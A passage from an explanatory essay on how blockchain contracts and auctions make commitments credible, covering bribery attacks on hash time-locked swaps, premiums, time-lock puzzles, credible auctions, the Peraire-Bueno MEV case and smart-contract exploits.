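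The result assumes that every block producer plans ahead and expects the others to do so. A producer who simply takes the best fee available now will record Alice's claim and end the attack. If such producers make 5% of blocks and the claim has 100 blocks to get through, the chance that none of them gets a turn is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so a longer deadline does help Alice. Such producers probably protected most Bitcoin contracts in 2020. About 97% of nodes ran Bitcoin Core, the standard software, which discarded any transaction whose timelock had not expired, so a producer using it would not have kept Bob's offer. That protection was an accident of software design, and Tsabary and colleagues removed it by changing about 150 lines of code.

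Bob has other ways to block Alice's claim. Winzer, Herd and Faust proposed one in which he sets up a separate contract that pays each producer for every block without the claim, according to Decentralized Thoughts (2022), in a post by the designers of a later repair. He could also flood the network with his own transactions until the deadline passes.

Singh and Mandal (2025) point out in *4-Swap* that either trader in a swap can use the attack. Bob can read the secret from Alice's pending claim to his ether, use it to take her bitcoin, and bribe block producers to delay her claim until he can recover the ether. Or Alice can take the ether and then bribe block producers to delay Bob's claim until she can recover her bitcoin. In both cases, one trader ends up with both the bitcoin and the ether, and no block producer has broken a rule.

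### Letting block producers confiscate the money

*MAD-HTLC* is also the name of the remedy that Tsabary and colleagues proposed, where MAD stands for "mutual assured destruction". It gives Bob a secret of his own, which he must reveal to get a refund after the deadline. Alice can still take the 100 with her secret. The remedy also lets anyone who knows both secrets take the money at any time. If Bob publishes a refund to compete with Alice's claim, both secrets become public, and a producer can keep the whole 100 instead of settling for a bribe.

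Bob also locks a deposit, which he gets back after the deadline unless someone uses both secrets to take it. Without the deposit, if Bob had already lost his claim to the 100, he could publish his secret out of spite and make Alice lose the 100 without losing anything himself.

This resembles the escrow that burns both traders' deposits, but the threat is more believable because a block producer profits from carrying it out. Tsabary and colleagues proved that following the protocol is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium if neither trader produces blocks or colludes with anyone who does.

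They also ran the contract on both main networks. On Bitcoin, the extra fees came to about ten cents. On Ethereum, Alice's claim used 58,035 units of gas, the measure of computation on which fees depend, compared with 34,734 for an ordinary HTLC. To test enforcement, they published two conflicting claims with low fees, which exposed both secrets, and nobody took the money. They then published their own transaction to confiscate it, with a higher fee. Someone else, probably running a front-running bot, slightly outbid them and took the deposit. So in 2020 strangers were ready to seize the money, but apparently only after seeing a transaction they could copy.

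Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues (2023) noticed in *He-HTLC* that the ban on collusion matters, because Bob and a block producer can together collect more by cheating than by behaving honestly. Suppose the payment is 100 and Bob's deposit is 20. If everyone is honest, Bob gets his 20 back and the producer earns only fees. But once Alice has published her claim, the producer can offer Bob 21 for his secret and use both secrets to take the 100. Bob gains 1, the producer gains 79, and Alice loses 100. Wadhwa and colleagues call this reverse bribery, because the producer is now the one paying.

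The two conspirators don't need to trust each other. Bob writes the confiscating transaction but sends the producer only its hash and a cryptographic proof that the contents are as agreed. The producer builds a block around that hash and includes the payment to Bob. Bob checks the block, adds the full transaction and publishes it. If he withholds the transaction, the block is invalid and neither of them gets anything.

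A larger deposit raises the price of Bob's secret. A producer with a share λ of blocks must pay Bob slightly more than the deposit, and in return gains the payment and a chance λ of also taking the deposit after the deadline. The deal is therefore worthwhile if the payment exceeds (1 − λ) times the deposit. Against a producer with a fifth of all blocks, Bob would need to lock at least 125 to secure a payment of 100. In a hybrid attack, Bob first bribes producers to delay Alice's claim until the deadline, when one producer can take both the payment and the deposit in the same block. This works with a deposit of any size, as long as the delay costs less than the payment.

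Producers need a way to negotiate with a dishonest Bob, and Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that none existed. They thought one might appear, because by 2021 producers with 99.9% of Ethereum's mining power were already earning extra income from private relay services.

Their repair, He-HTLC, keeps confiscation but makes it less profitable. If Alice reveals her secret, she gets the payment and Bob gets his deposit. If she does not, Bob can reveal his secret after the deadline, but he must wait a fixed number of blocks for his money. During the wait, anyone with both secrets can take the deposit, in which case the contract destroys the payment. A producer who confiscates now gets only 20, so he would lose money by paying Bob 21 for the secret.

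The wait deters ordinary bribery because every producer who gets a turn during it can confiscate the deposit, so Bob has to pay each of them more than the deposit is worth. With a payment of 100, a deposit of 25 and six independent producers during the wait, Bob would spend more than 150 to recover 125. Decentralized Thoughts gives the general condition as a deposit above v/(κ − 1), where v is the payment and κ is the number of different producers who are not colluding with Bob. Six producers require a deposit above 20, and eleven require one above 10, so Bob can lock less money if he accepts a longer wait for his refund. The deposit must not exceed the payment, or Alice and the producers would have a reason to collude against Bob.

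The number κ is hard to know in advance. If a few large pools produce most blocks, a wait of 20 blocks may involve only four or five decision-makers, and some of them may cooperate.

Awathare argues in *Decentralized Exchange that Mitigate a Bribery Attack* (2025) that He-HTLC is vulnerable even when both traders are honest. Producers can agree to ignore Alice's claim until the deadline, wait for Bob to ask for his refund, and then use both secrets to take and share his deposit. The attack seems to require Bob to ask for a refund without noticing that Alice's claim is pending, though a careless program could easily do that.

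Awathare's alternative, DEMBA, removes block producers' power to confiscate. Both traders lock deposits and recover them by revealing secrets that commit them to an outcome. The contract then carries out the transfer. Alice has two secrets. One directs the payment to her, the other returns it to Bob, and revealing both destroys it. If Bob has bribed producers to suppress her claim, she reveals both. She has probably lost the payment by then, so she gives up little by destroying it.

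In Awathare's tests on Bitcoin, Alice's claim cost 42% less than with MAD-HTLC and 17% more than with He-HTLC. Awathare also reports in the preprint that Bob's refund costs 150% less than with MAD-HTLC, which cannot be literally true. The security proof is game-theoretic and assumes that everyone involved maximises profit.

### Walking away

A trader can harm the other party to a swap without bribing anyone. If Alice locks her bitcoin and Bob does nothing, she waits 48 hours to get it back and pays fees to lock and recover it. Bob has paid nothing, so the griefing factor, the ratio of her loss to his, is infinite. If both have locked their coins and Alice abandons the swap, Bob's ether is stuck for 24 hours, although her own bitcoin is stuck for longer.

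Alice also has a better reason to hesitate, because once Bob has locked his ether, she can watch the market for nearly a day before deciding whether to use the secret. This gives her an American option, which is the right but not the obligation to trade at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. Buyers normally pay for an option, but Alice gets this one from Bob for free.

Suppose the ether is equally likely to rise from 1,000 to 1,100 or fall to 900 while the bitcoin stays at 1,000. If it rises, Alice completes the swap and gains 100. If it falls, she lets the swap expire and loses only time. She gains 50 on average, and Bob is 50 worse off on average than if he had kept his ether.

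The usual remedy is a premium, a deposit that goes to Bob if Alice walks away. Ignoring fees, her gains are as follows.

| Value of the ether | No premium | Premium of 30 | Premium of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1,100 | +100, completes | +100, completes | +100, completes |
| Falls to 900 | 0, walks away | −30, walks away | −100, completes |
| Average | +50 | +35 | 0 |

A premium of 30 compensates Bob a little but does not deter Alice from backing out, which saves her 100. To bind her, the premium must exceed that saving. It must therefore cover the largest price move that the traders want the deal to survive, and cryptocurrency prices can move a long way in a day.

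Alternatively, Alice can pay Bob a fixed 50 at the start and keep her choice open. The 50 is a fair price for the option, but paying it does not commit her to anything. *Transferable Cross-Chain Options* (2022) reviews proposals of both kinds, along with work by Han and colleagues, who priced the unfairness of swaps with the Cox-Ross-Rubinstein model. That model divides time into steps in which the price goes either up or down, and the example here is a single step.

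*Atomic Swaptions* (2018) assumes that a short enough deadline makes the option's value negligible. But the value falls only with the square root of the time allowed, so cutting the deadline by a factor of 24, from a day to an hour, cuts the value only by a factor of about five. If the exchange rate typically moves 3% in a day, a standard approximation values the option on a trade of 1,000 at about 12 with a one-day deadline and 2.4 with a one-hour deadline. The shorter deadline also leaves much less time to complete the swap if the network is slow or censored.

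After Alice locks her bitcoin, Bob can also watch the price before locking his ether. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs* (2020) shows that he too may do better by quitting. In its model, swaps are more likely to go through if the traders adjust the exchange rate as prices move.

Requiring premiums from both traders complicates the procedure. Singh and Mandal describe a 2021 design by Xue and Herlihy in which each trader locks a premium alongside the other's coins. If Alice walks away after both have locked, she forfeits her premium but collects Bob's, so only the difference deters her. If Bob's premium is 20, hers must now exceed 120 to keep her in the swap after the price fall in the example. The design needs six transactions, compared with four for a simple swap and five for a 2022 design by Nadahalli and colleagues. One trader can also still leave after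 the other has locked the first premium.

4-Swap brings the number of transactions back to four by putting each trader's coins and the other's premium into one locking transaction. The traders sign everything beforehand, and each can publish only the transaction that locks the other's coins. The trader who knows the secret publishes first. The second trader must then publish the matching transaction or take an early refund, because otherwise the first can use the secret to collect the second's coins without giving anything in return. To deter bribery, 4-Swap uses MAD-HTLC's rule that lets block producers seize the money when a claim and a competing refund are both public. Each trader locks a further deposit for this purpose.

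Singh and Mandal show that rational traders would follow the protocol, but only under demanding assumptions. Both traders must already own some of the currency they want to receive, messages must arrive promptly, and everyone must be able to see pending transactions on both blockchains. They also assume that a trader who forfeits any of the premium loses more than he could gain from the exchange, so the proof holds only for price moves small enough for the premiums to cover. They leave out reverse bribery because preventing it would take more transactions. This omission is serious for large trades because 4-Swap relies on the same kind of confiscation as MAD-HTLC.

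### Delaying information instead of money

The reliability of a deadline on a blockchain depends on the incentives of the block producers, who record transactions. Someone who relies on a deadline has to ask who will produce the blocks before it expires, and how much anyone would gain by paying them to delay a transaction. Other methods can delay the release of information without relying on block producers.

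Rivest, Shamir and Wagner described a time-lock puzzle in 1996. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large secret primes to get a number n, then encrypts a message with a key. Anyone can find the key by starting with a given number and squaring it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The creator can skip most of the work because she knows the primes.

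In a small example, the primes are 11 and 23, so n is 253, and the starting number is 2. Ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The solver has in effect raised 2 to the power of 1,024. The author knows that powers of 2 repeat after (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 steps, so she can replace 1,024 with its remainder, 144, and still get 71. The shortcut saves little work here, but with trillions of squarings it lets her finish in moments a calculation that takes everyone else years.

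The delay depends on nobody factoring n or finding a shortcut for the squaring, and on the puzzle's author correctly guessing how fast future computers will be. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle that he expected to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. Someone also has to be willing to run a computer for the whole period, so a puzzle sets a minimum delay but doesn't guarantee that the message will come out on time.

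Timelock encryption instead ties decryption to a scheduled time. A group of independent operators shares a signing key, split so that a fixed number of them must cooperate to use it. At regular intervals, called rounds, they publish a signature on the current round's number. Anyone can encrypt a message to a future round, and that round's signature will decrypt it. The drand network, run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy, publishes signatures that can be used this way. Nobody has to spend years computing, but the sender must trust that too few operators will collude to produce the signature early and that enough will still be running to produce it on time.

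Both methods fix a weakness in the sealed bids described earlier, where a bidder who published only a hash could refuse to reveal a bid she regretted. If she encrypts the bid to a future round, others can open it without her help when that round arrives. The auction still needs a penalty for bidders who encrypt nonsense instead of a bid. Once the encrypted message is public, she cannot withdraw it or make its release depend on what anyone else does. This unconditional release suits a bid but is of little use to an extortionist who wants to offer silence in return for payment.

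## Sellers and auctioneers that bind themselves

Sealing the bids in an auction binds the bidders but doesn't stop the auctioneer from cheating. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who sees both bids can enter a bid of 99 from an invented bidder and collect 99. The winner can't tell, because a real rival might have bid 99.

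Fake bids by the auctioneer undermine the main reason for holding a second-price auction. A bidder can normally bid what the item is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If she expects the auctioneer to add a fake bid just below hers, she is in effect paying her own bid, so she has to guess how far she can lower it without losing. The auctioneer may suffer too, since bidders who distrust him will bid less.

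Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer earns the most on average by following his own rules, even though he could cheat in ways that no single bidder would detect. They proved a trilemma, which Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, summarize. An auction of a single item that maximises the seller's revenue cannot be credible, reward truthful bids and finish within a fixed number of rounds. It can have any two of these properties:

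- A second-price auction with sealed bids is truthful and takes one round, but it is not credible.
- A first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, is credible and takes one round. A fake bid below hers changes nothing, and one above it loses the sale. But bidders have to bid less than their true value to make a profit.
- An ascending auction is truthful and credible. The auctioneer can pretend that a rival is still bidding, but he doesn't know when the last real bidder will drop out. However, no fixed limit on the number of rounds is possible.

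All three versions include a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. The trilemma matters in online advertising because an ascending auction is impractical when the sale has to finish before a web page loads. Ferreira and Weinberg note that major advertising exchanges have switched from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted to know how the sale was run.

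### Fining bids that stay sealed

Ferreira and Weinberg get around the trilemma by assuming that the auctioneer cannot break a cryptographic commitment. Their auction takes two rounds.

1. Each bidder sends a sealed bid, and the auctioneer forwards it to all the others.
2. Each bidder opens her bid, and the auctioneer forwards that too.

The highest opened bid wins if it meets the reserve price. When all bidders' values come from the same distribution, the winner pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve price, whichever is larger. Anyone who left a bid sealed pays the winner a fine.

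The auctioneer can still enter fake bids, but he has to commit to them before he sees any real ones. If he had to open them all, they would only act as a reserve price, which he could have announced anyway. But nobody can force a bidder to open a bid, and the auction can't stop whenever one stays sealed, because then anyone could wreck it by bidding and disappearing. The auction instead ignores unopened bids, so the auctioneer can enter several fakes and open only the ones that help him.

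Suppose the seller seals fake bids at 70, 90 and 110, and the real bids are 100 and 60. He opens the 70 and the 90, leaves the 110 sealed and collects 90 instead of 60. A fine of 25 for the unopened bid would leave him with 65, so he would still gain by cheating, but a fine of 40 would leave him with 50, less than he would have made honestly. The fine goes to the bidder he overcharged.

But he has to choose his fake bids without knowing the highest real bid, so he cares about the average result. In the table, the second-highest real bid stays at 60 and the highest varies.

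| Highest real bid | Honest price | Fakes he leaves sealed | Collects, no fine | Collects, fine of 40 per sealed fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 90 and 110 | 70 | −10 |
| 100 | 60 | 110 | 90 | 50 |
| 120 | 60 | none | 110 | 110 |

When the highest real bid is 80 and there is a fine, he does better to open all the fakes, let one of them win and sell nothing. If the three cases are equally likely, the fakes earn him an average of 90 without a fine and about 53 with one. (A single fake at 79 would earn 79 every time without incurring a fine, but he could do as well by announcing a reserve price. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore start with the reserve price that earns the seller the most and ask whether any set of fakes can beat it.)

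### How large the fine must be

The necessary fine depends on how likely bidders are to have very high values. If no one values the item at more than 1,000, a fine of 1,001 is enough, because the auctioneer would lose money whenever he hid a fake and sold the item. Without such a maximum, the answer depends on the shape of the distribution. Let F(v) be the probability that a bidder's value is at most v, and f(v) the density at v. The bidder's *virtual value* is

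φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

Economists call a distribution α-strongly regular if φ rises by at least α each time v rises by 1. A higher α means very high values are rarer.

If α is at least 1, values have a *monotone hazard rate*, meaning that as the price rises, the share of remaining buyers who would refuse a further small increase never falls. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that for such values a fine equal to the reserve price is sufficient, however many bidders there are. The exponential distribution is the borderline case. With exponential values that average 100, the best reserve price is 100, so a fine of 100 is sufficient.

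If α is between 0 and 1, high values are more common. For example, α is one half for a Pareto distribution in which doubling the price leaves a quarter as many willing buyers. A finite fine still works when there is one real bidder. With several, Ferreira and Weinberg prove only that a large enough fine lets the auctioneer earn almost as much honestly as she could by cheating. For ten bidders, an α of one half and a gap of 1% between honest and cheating earnings, their formula gives a fine of 160,000 times the reserve price. A smaller fine might be enough, but they don't prove it. An honest bidder must also be able to pay the fine if her connection fails before she opens her bid.

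When α is 0, there may be no fine that works. Suppose there is one real buyer, and the probability that she values the item at x or more is 1/x for every x above 1. Any price the seller sets then earns 1 on average. Let the fine for each hidden bid be L, and let the auctioneer seal fake bids of 9L, 81L and 729L. Once he sees her bid, he opens the fakes below it and hides the rest, and she pays the highest one he opened. If her bid is below all three, he opens them all and sells nothing. Each of the three prices earns him nearly 1 on average, for a total of about 2.8. Fines cost him only about 0.2 on average, because she rarely bids enough for him to hide anything. He therefore earns about 2.6 instead of 1. A larger fine makes no difference, since he can raise the fakes in proportion.

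### Letting the bidders hear each other

Bidders in this auction communicate only with the auctioneer, so he can tell them different things. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2024) gives an example with two real bidders, A and B. The auctioneer never tells B that A exists. He gets A to open her bid, and only then sends B a sealed fake bid from an invented bidder, C, set slightly above A's. B sees no sign that the auctioneer chose C's bid after learning A's.

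Chitra and colleagues instead have the bidders post everything on a public channel, such as a blockchain. Everyone sees the same sealed bids at the same time, and nobody can add one after the opening starts. Each bidder locks collateral in advance, which goes to the winner if she doesn't open her bid. They prove that with enough collateral, this auction is credible for every α above 0, including the Pareto distributions for which the private version failed, but that α = 0 remains a problem. The collateral depends on the number of bidders and the distribution of values but not on anyone's own bid, so posting it doesn't reveal the bid.

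The proof assumes that the auctioneer can add messages to the channel but cannot delete or delay anyone else's. Bribed block producers can break that assumption. If they keep an honest bidder from revealing her bid before the deadline, she loses both the auction and her collateral.

### The block producer sees the orders first

*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) compares block producers to auctioneers, because both can see other people's commitments before choosing their own moves. A trade on Ethereum usually waits in public before it enters a block. Anyone who can get a transaction in ahead of it can profit at the trader's expense, which is called front-running.

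Suppose an exchange contract holds 1,000 ether and 1,000,000 tokens, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays the same. A trader offers 100 ether and will accept no fewer than 82,000 tokens. If her order went through alone, she would receive 90,909. But a bot sees the order and first buys 47,619 tokens for 50 ether, which raises the price. The trader then gets only 82,816 tokens, about 9% fewer, and the bot immediately sells its tokens for 59.7 ether, a gain of 9.7 ether ignoring fees. This is called a sandwich attack. The bot can work out from her minimum of 82,000 how far it can raise her price, just as the dishonest auctioneer can from the bid of 100.

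Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit available from adding or reordering transactions. CoinDesk's *How 2 Brothers Allegedly Cheated a Noxious-But-Accepted Ethereum Practice for $25M* (2024) describes the market that has developed around it. Bots called searchers look for profitable trades and pay specialists called builders to put them in the right order. Validators, Ethereum's block producers, then publish the finished blocks. About 90% of validators used a program called MEV-Boost to obtain blocks this way.

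The searchers need protection too, since a validator who saw their plans could exploit them. As BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* explains, a go-between called a relay keeps the block's contents secret until the validator has signed a promise to publish the block unchanged. Like the auction, this arrangement combines a sealed message with a fine. A validator who signs two different blocks for the same turn loses part of the deposit that every validator must lock up and is expelled from the network.

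In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno showed that the fine was too small. They had set up 16 validators and picked three bots that lacked certain safety checks, according to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026) and BTC-ECHO.

1. The brothers placed eight bait orders, timed for when one of their validators was due to produce a block.
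2. The bots prepared to sandwich the orders, and a relay called Ultrasound offered the validator a block containing the bots' trades.
3. The validator signed a block header in which two fields were set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents.
4. The brothers built a different block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of the same tokens, at the high price the bots had just created.

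The bots lost about $25 million in 12 seconds and were left with nearly worthless tokens. Their trades were meant to go through in a set order or not at all, but this protected them only if the validator published the block it was given. The penalty for signing twice was 1 ether, or about $1,800 at the time, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*. The gain was almost 14,000 times as large. Even losing the standard deposit of 32 ether, then worth about $58,000, would not have deterred the brothers. A fixed deposit works badly here because nobody can say in advance how much a single block might be worth to a cheat. Fines fail in an auction with extreme values for the same reason.

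US prosecutors charged the brothers with fraud and money laundering offences in May 2024. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury deadlocked in November 2025 after a three-week trial, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial. Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reports that prosecutors asked for a new trial to begin as early as February 2026. Clarke acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026, and closed the case. It is therefore wrong to describe the episode as a theft established in court.

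Clarke ruled that the government had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. Placing a bait order was not a promise to include it in a block. The false fields in the header had not influenced the relay, because it never checked them. Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use." She did not decide whether the brothers had acted morally or committed some other crime. At an earlier hearing, DL News reports, the defence stressed the lack of terms of service, and Clarke asked about the penalty for signing twice. That penalty did not amount to a promise whose breach was fraud. Anyone who relies on a validator's signature should therefore compare the deposit, which may be the only remedy, with what the validator could gain.

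### Reopening a deal after the other side has invested

An auction ends quickly, but many agreements last for months, and one party may try to change the terms once the other has spent money it can't recover. Economists call this hold-up. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) discusses the case of the Alaska Packers Association, which hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents per salmon, and shipped them to its cannery in Alaska. Once there, the fishermen refused to fish for less than $100. The company agreed but later contested the increase. A trial court sided with the fishermen, but an appeals court sided with the company.

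The courts disagreed partly because the facts were hard to establish. The fishermen may have exploited the company's position, or they may honestly have believed that its nets were inadequate. Courts encourage hold-up if they enforce every new deal, but refusing to enforce any would prevent reasonable changes.

Holden and Malani use invented figures for Apple and its glass supplier, Corning, to show how renegotiation can deter investment. Without any special investment, the glass is worth 32 to Apple and costs Corning 16 to make. Apple can spend 5 to raise its value to 40, and Corning can spend 5 to cut its cost to 10. If both invest, their joint gain is 40 − 10 − 5 − 5 = 20. But if they renegotiate the price after investing and split the extra gains equally, Apple gets only 4 of the 8 its investment created, and Corning gets 3 of its 6. Both amounts are less than the 5 each would spend,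 so neither invests and the joint gain is 32 − 16 = 16.

One remedy from the economics literature is to fix the bargaining procedure in advance. Apple gets to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If Corning refuses, it can insist on a default deal to supply five-sixths of the order for 23.33. That deal leaves Corning with 10 if it invests (23.33 − 8.33 − 5) and also 10 if it does not (23.33 − 13.33). Corning is therefore indifferent between the two, and a small adjustment to the deal would make investing the better choice. Apple need only offer Corning what it would get from the default deal, so Apple keeps the full 8 from its own investment. Both invest, and the joint gain returns to 20.

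The procedure fails if Apple can make a second offer or refuse the default deal. Holden and Malani would have a smart contract impose a penalty for either. Paying the penalty to Corning would distort Corning's incentives, and under an ordinary contract, the two companies could agree to cancel a payment to an outsider. So the code sends the money to randomly generated addresses and publishes their secret keys, allowing anyone to take it. This solves the problem in Schelling's house example, where the seller could buy off the third party. However, destroying the money would be safer, because block producers and their bots would probably take it first, and Apple might be working with one of them.

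The main legal objection is that courts dislike penalty clauses, which require a party to pay more than the harm it has caused. Apple could also ask a judge to stop the payment. Holden and Malani reply that a judge cannot halt or reverse a payment the code is already set to make. If a court orders Corning to compensate Apple, the code can increase the penalty by the same amount, so an intended penalty of 100 becomes 100 + D when the award is D. They think a general ban on smart contracts is unlikely because the technology has other valuable uses. They also think a ban on penalties would be hard to enforce because both parties want the penalty when they sign. Holden and Malani expect courts to intervene mainly when a stronger party has coerced a weaker one.

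The reply about compensation is weaker than it looks, because the code can take only what Apple has locked up or arranged to borrow. If that amount is 500, a court could order Corning to repay whatever Apple lost, up to 500, and Apple would no longer fear the penalty. A court might hesitate to charge Corning for money it never received, but it would have the power to do so. The code would also need an oracle to report the judgment.

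Side deals are another weakness, because Apple could obey the contract and then demand a discount on a separate order. Holden and Malani suggest giving the code access to the companies' messages and bank accounts, or penalising any later sale at a lower price. The code still could not monitor conversations in person, and the penalty would also punish an honest discount when Corning's costs fell. They accept that a contract which blocks all renegotiation makes sense only if the parties expect hold-up to cost them more than inflexibility. Holden and Malani had both consulted for a blockchain start-up, and Malani advised a blockchain company, though they say neither relationship bears on their argument.

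### A seller who can still change her mind

Holden and Malani want to take away the power to change a deal, but *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023) shows that a seller can benefit from a smart contract even if she keeps that power. The paper starts from a problem that the economist Ronald Coase described in 1972. A monopolist who sells a durable good wants to charge a high price, but once the keenest buyers have bought, she will want to cut the price for the rest. Buyers who expect this will wait. The Coase conjecture is that if she can change her price often enough, she will have to start close to what the least keen buyer would pay.

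Suppose there is one buyer, who values the item at 3 with probability 0.95 and at 1 otherwise. The item costs the seller nothing to produce. If she could commit to a price of 3 forever, she would earn 2.85 on average. If she can't, and both are patient, she will earn only about 1, according to the conjecture.

In Brzustowski and colleagues' model, the seller can offer a contract that runs from one period to the next, but she can replace it at the start of any period without the buyer's consent. The buyer reports his value privately to the contract, and the seller never sees it. With the figures above, their formulas give the following terms.

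1. If he reports 3, he gets to buy at once for about 1.77, with a probability of about 97%. If he reports 1, there is no sale in the first period.
2. In each later period, the contract sells the item with a small fixed probability, at a price equal to his report. If the parties value a payment next period 1% less than the same payment now, this probability is about 1.5%.

A buyer who values the item at 3 could report 1 and wait for the lower price. He would eventually gain 2, but the expected delay makes that worth 1.2 today. Reporting truthfully also gives him 1.2 on average, so he has no reason to lie.

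The seller can replace the contract whenever she likes, but she would be worse off if she did. If the first period passes without a sale, the probability that the buyer has the high value drops to one third. She could start again with a price of 1, which he would certainly accept, or a price of 3, which he would accept one time in three. Either would earn her 1 on average. Keeping the contract earns her about 1.01, because it already has his report and can charge him the right price. If she abandoned it, she would lose that information and have to give a high-value buyer a new reason to reveal his value.

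| | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Lost through delay or no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller commits to a price of 3 | 2.85 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Coase conjecture, price near 1 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Replaceable contract | 1.71 | 1.14 | 0.05 |

The seller's gain comes at the high-value buyer's expense. Under the Coase conjecture he would buy almost immediately for about 1 and gain 2, but here he gains only 1.2. The low-value buyer gains nothing in either case, since he pays exactly what the item is worth to him, but here he waits much longer for it, and some of the value of the trade is lost to the delay.

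By the theorem, the seller's best equilibrium gives her at least this much, however patient the parties are. Other equilibria may give her less, and Brzustowski and colleagues do not know which contract would be best for her. They also show that she would gain nothing by keeping the contract and offering the buyer a price of 1 on the side whenever it failed to produce a sale.

The result depends on the seller never learning the buyer's report. Messages to a smart contract are normally public, so Brzustowski and colleagues propose that the buyer encrypt his report and keep the key, which he would enter in each period. But if he entered the key publicly, the seller could decrypt the report. If she learned that he valued the item at 3, she could replace the contract with one that charged him nearly 3.

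## Checking that the code does what was promised

All the designs so far depend on the program matching its description. A smart contract commits its author to what the code does, which may differ from what the author meant or what the other party understood. An exploit is a use of a contract that its code allows but its authors did not intend, usually to take funds. Nodes process an exploit like any other transaction, because it breaks none of their rules.

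A flaw in the code can undo a commitment as well as lose money. Suppose a thief empties the contract that holds the seller's deposit of 70 before she ships the crate. She has lost the 70 whether she ships or not, so the deposit no longer gives her a reason to ship. A fault that freezes the deposit forever has the same effect, and an extortionist who loses his deposit either way is free to drop his threat. After a theft, the buyer can at least see that the money is gone. He is worse off if only the seller knows of a flaw that lets her take the deposit back after cheating, because the contract will look sound until she uses the flaw.

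### Common errors and two cases

Four kinds of error recur:

- *Arithmetic.* A calculation gives a number too large for the space the program reserves for it, and the stored value wraps round to a small or negative one.
- *Access control.* The program lets anyone use a function meant only for the owner.
- *Repeated entry.* The contract pays out before updating its own records, so the recipient can call it again and collect twice, as happened to an investment fund called The DAO in 2016.
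- *Manipulable prices.* The contract values assets at a price that a trader can briefly push up or down, as happened at the exchange Mango Markets in 2022.

Price manipulation often uses a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, so attackers need little money of their own. In *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack*, White describes a vault that held $3.43 million and left small deposits out of its price calculation. Copycats followed the first thief and emptied the vault within minutes. The manager paused the contract 40 minutes after the first transactions.

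The Parity wallet freeze of 2017 came from an access-control error. Parity Technologies supplied wallets that needed signatures from several key holders, like the three-key escrow described earlier. On Ethereum such a wallet is itself a smart contract, and Parity's wallets all relied on one shared contract for their instructions. According to the law firm Proskauer, whoever first ran the shared contract's setup function would become its owner, and Parity had never run it. In November a user called devops199 ran it, then used the owner's power to delete the contract. This blocked 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, according to Parity's account, quoted by Sophos. The ether was worth about $170 million at that week's price of about $330. The owners still had their keys, but the wallets no longer had any instructions for using them, so nobody could withdraw the ether.

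Finance Magnates' *Parity* reports that in August a user of the code-sharing site GitHub had recommended running the setup function, but Parity put the change off to a later update. Parity said that the Ethereum Foundation's developers and others had audited the original wallet, but Parity had since reorganised the code into shared contracts. Fortune (2017) quotes the researcher Patrick McCorry as saying that only a hard fork, a change to the blockchain's own rules, could bring the shared contract back. Ethereum's users did not agree to one.

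In January 2026, hackers took 8,535 ether from Truebit's contract, which had been live since 2021. The ether was worth $26.44 million, according to The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026). The flaw was an arithmetic error in which a number that goes out of range wraps around to a wrong value. DL News notes that people who write and audit new contracts now check rigorously for such errors, but those checks did not protect the code Truebit had already deployed. Nearly five years without a theft was not reliable evidence that the contract was safe, because attackers' methods improve while an old contract stays the same.

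### How much attackers take, and by what route

The companies that count cryptocurrency thefts also sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. They also classify thefts in different ways. CertiK, which audits contracts, gives losses by cause for the first half of 2026 in *Hack3D* (2026). Batycka (2025), in *Crypto lost to hacks and scams in H1 2025 tops 2024 total*, gives CertiK's figures by cause for the first half of 2025.

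| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised wallets | over $1.7 billion, 34 incidents | $445 million, 33 incidents |
| Phishing (tricking people into handing over access or money) | $410 million, 132 incidents | $366 million, 63 incidents |
| Flaws in code | $283 million, 114 incidents | $152 million, 204 incidents |
| All causes | $2.47 billion | $1.32 billion |
| Share of losses due to code | 11.4% | 11.5% |

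Code flaws account for most of the incidents in 2026 and about a ninth of the money. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) shows the same split. TRM, which sells tools for tracing stolen funds, counted 207 hacks and $972 million in losses. Contract exploits made up 125 of the hacks, but attacks on keys, signing systems and other infrastructure accounted for 76% of the losses. TRM leaves out phishing, and without it CertiK's total would be $949 million, so the two firms roughly agree. The Defiant (2026) reports that a third firm, Blockaid, attributes 74% of stolen funds to operational failures such as compromised keys.

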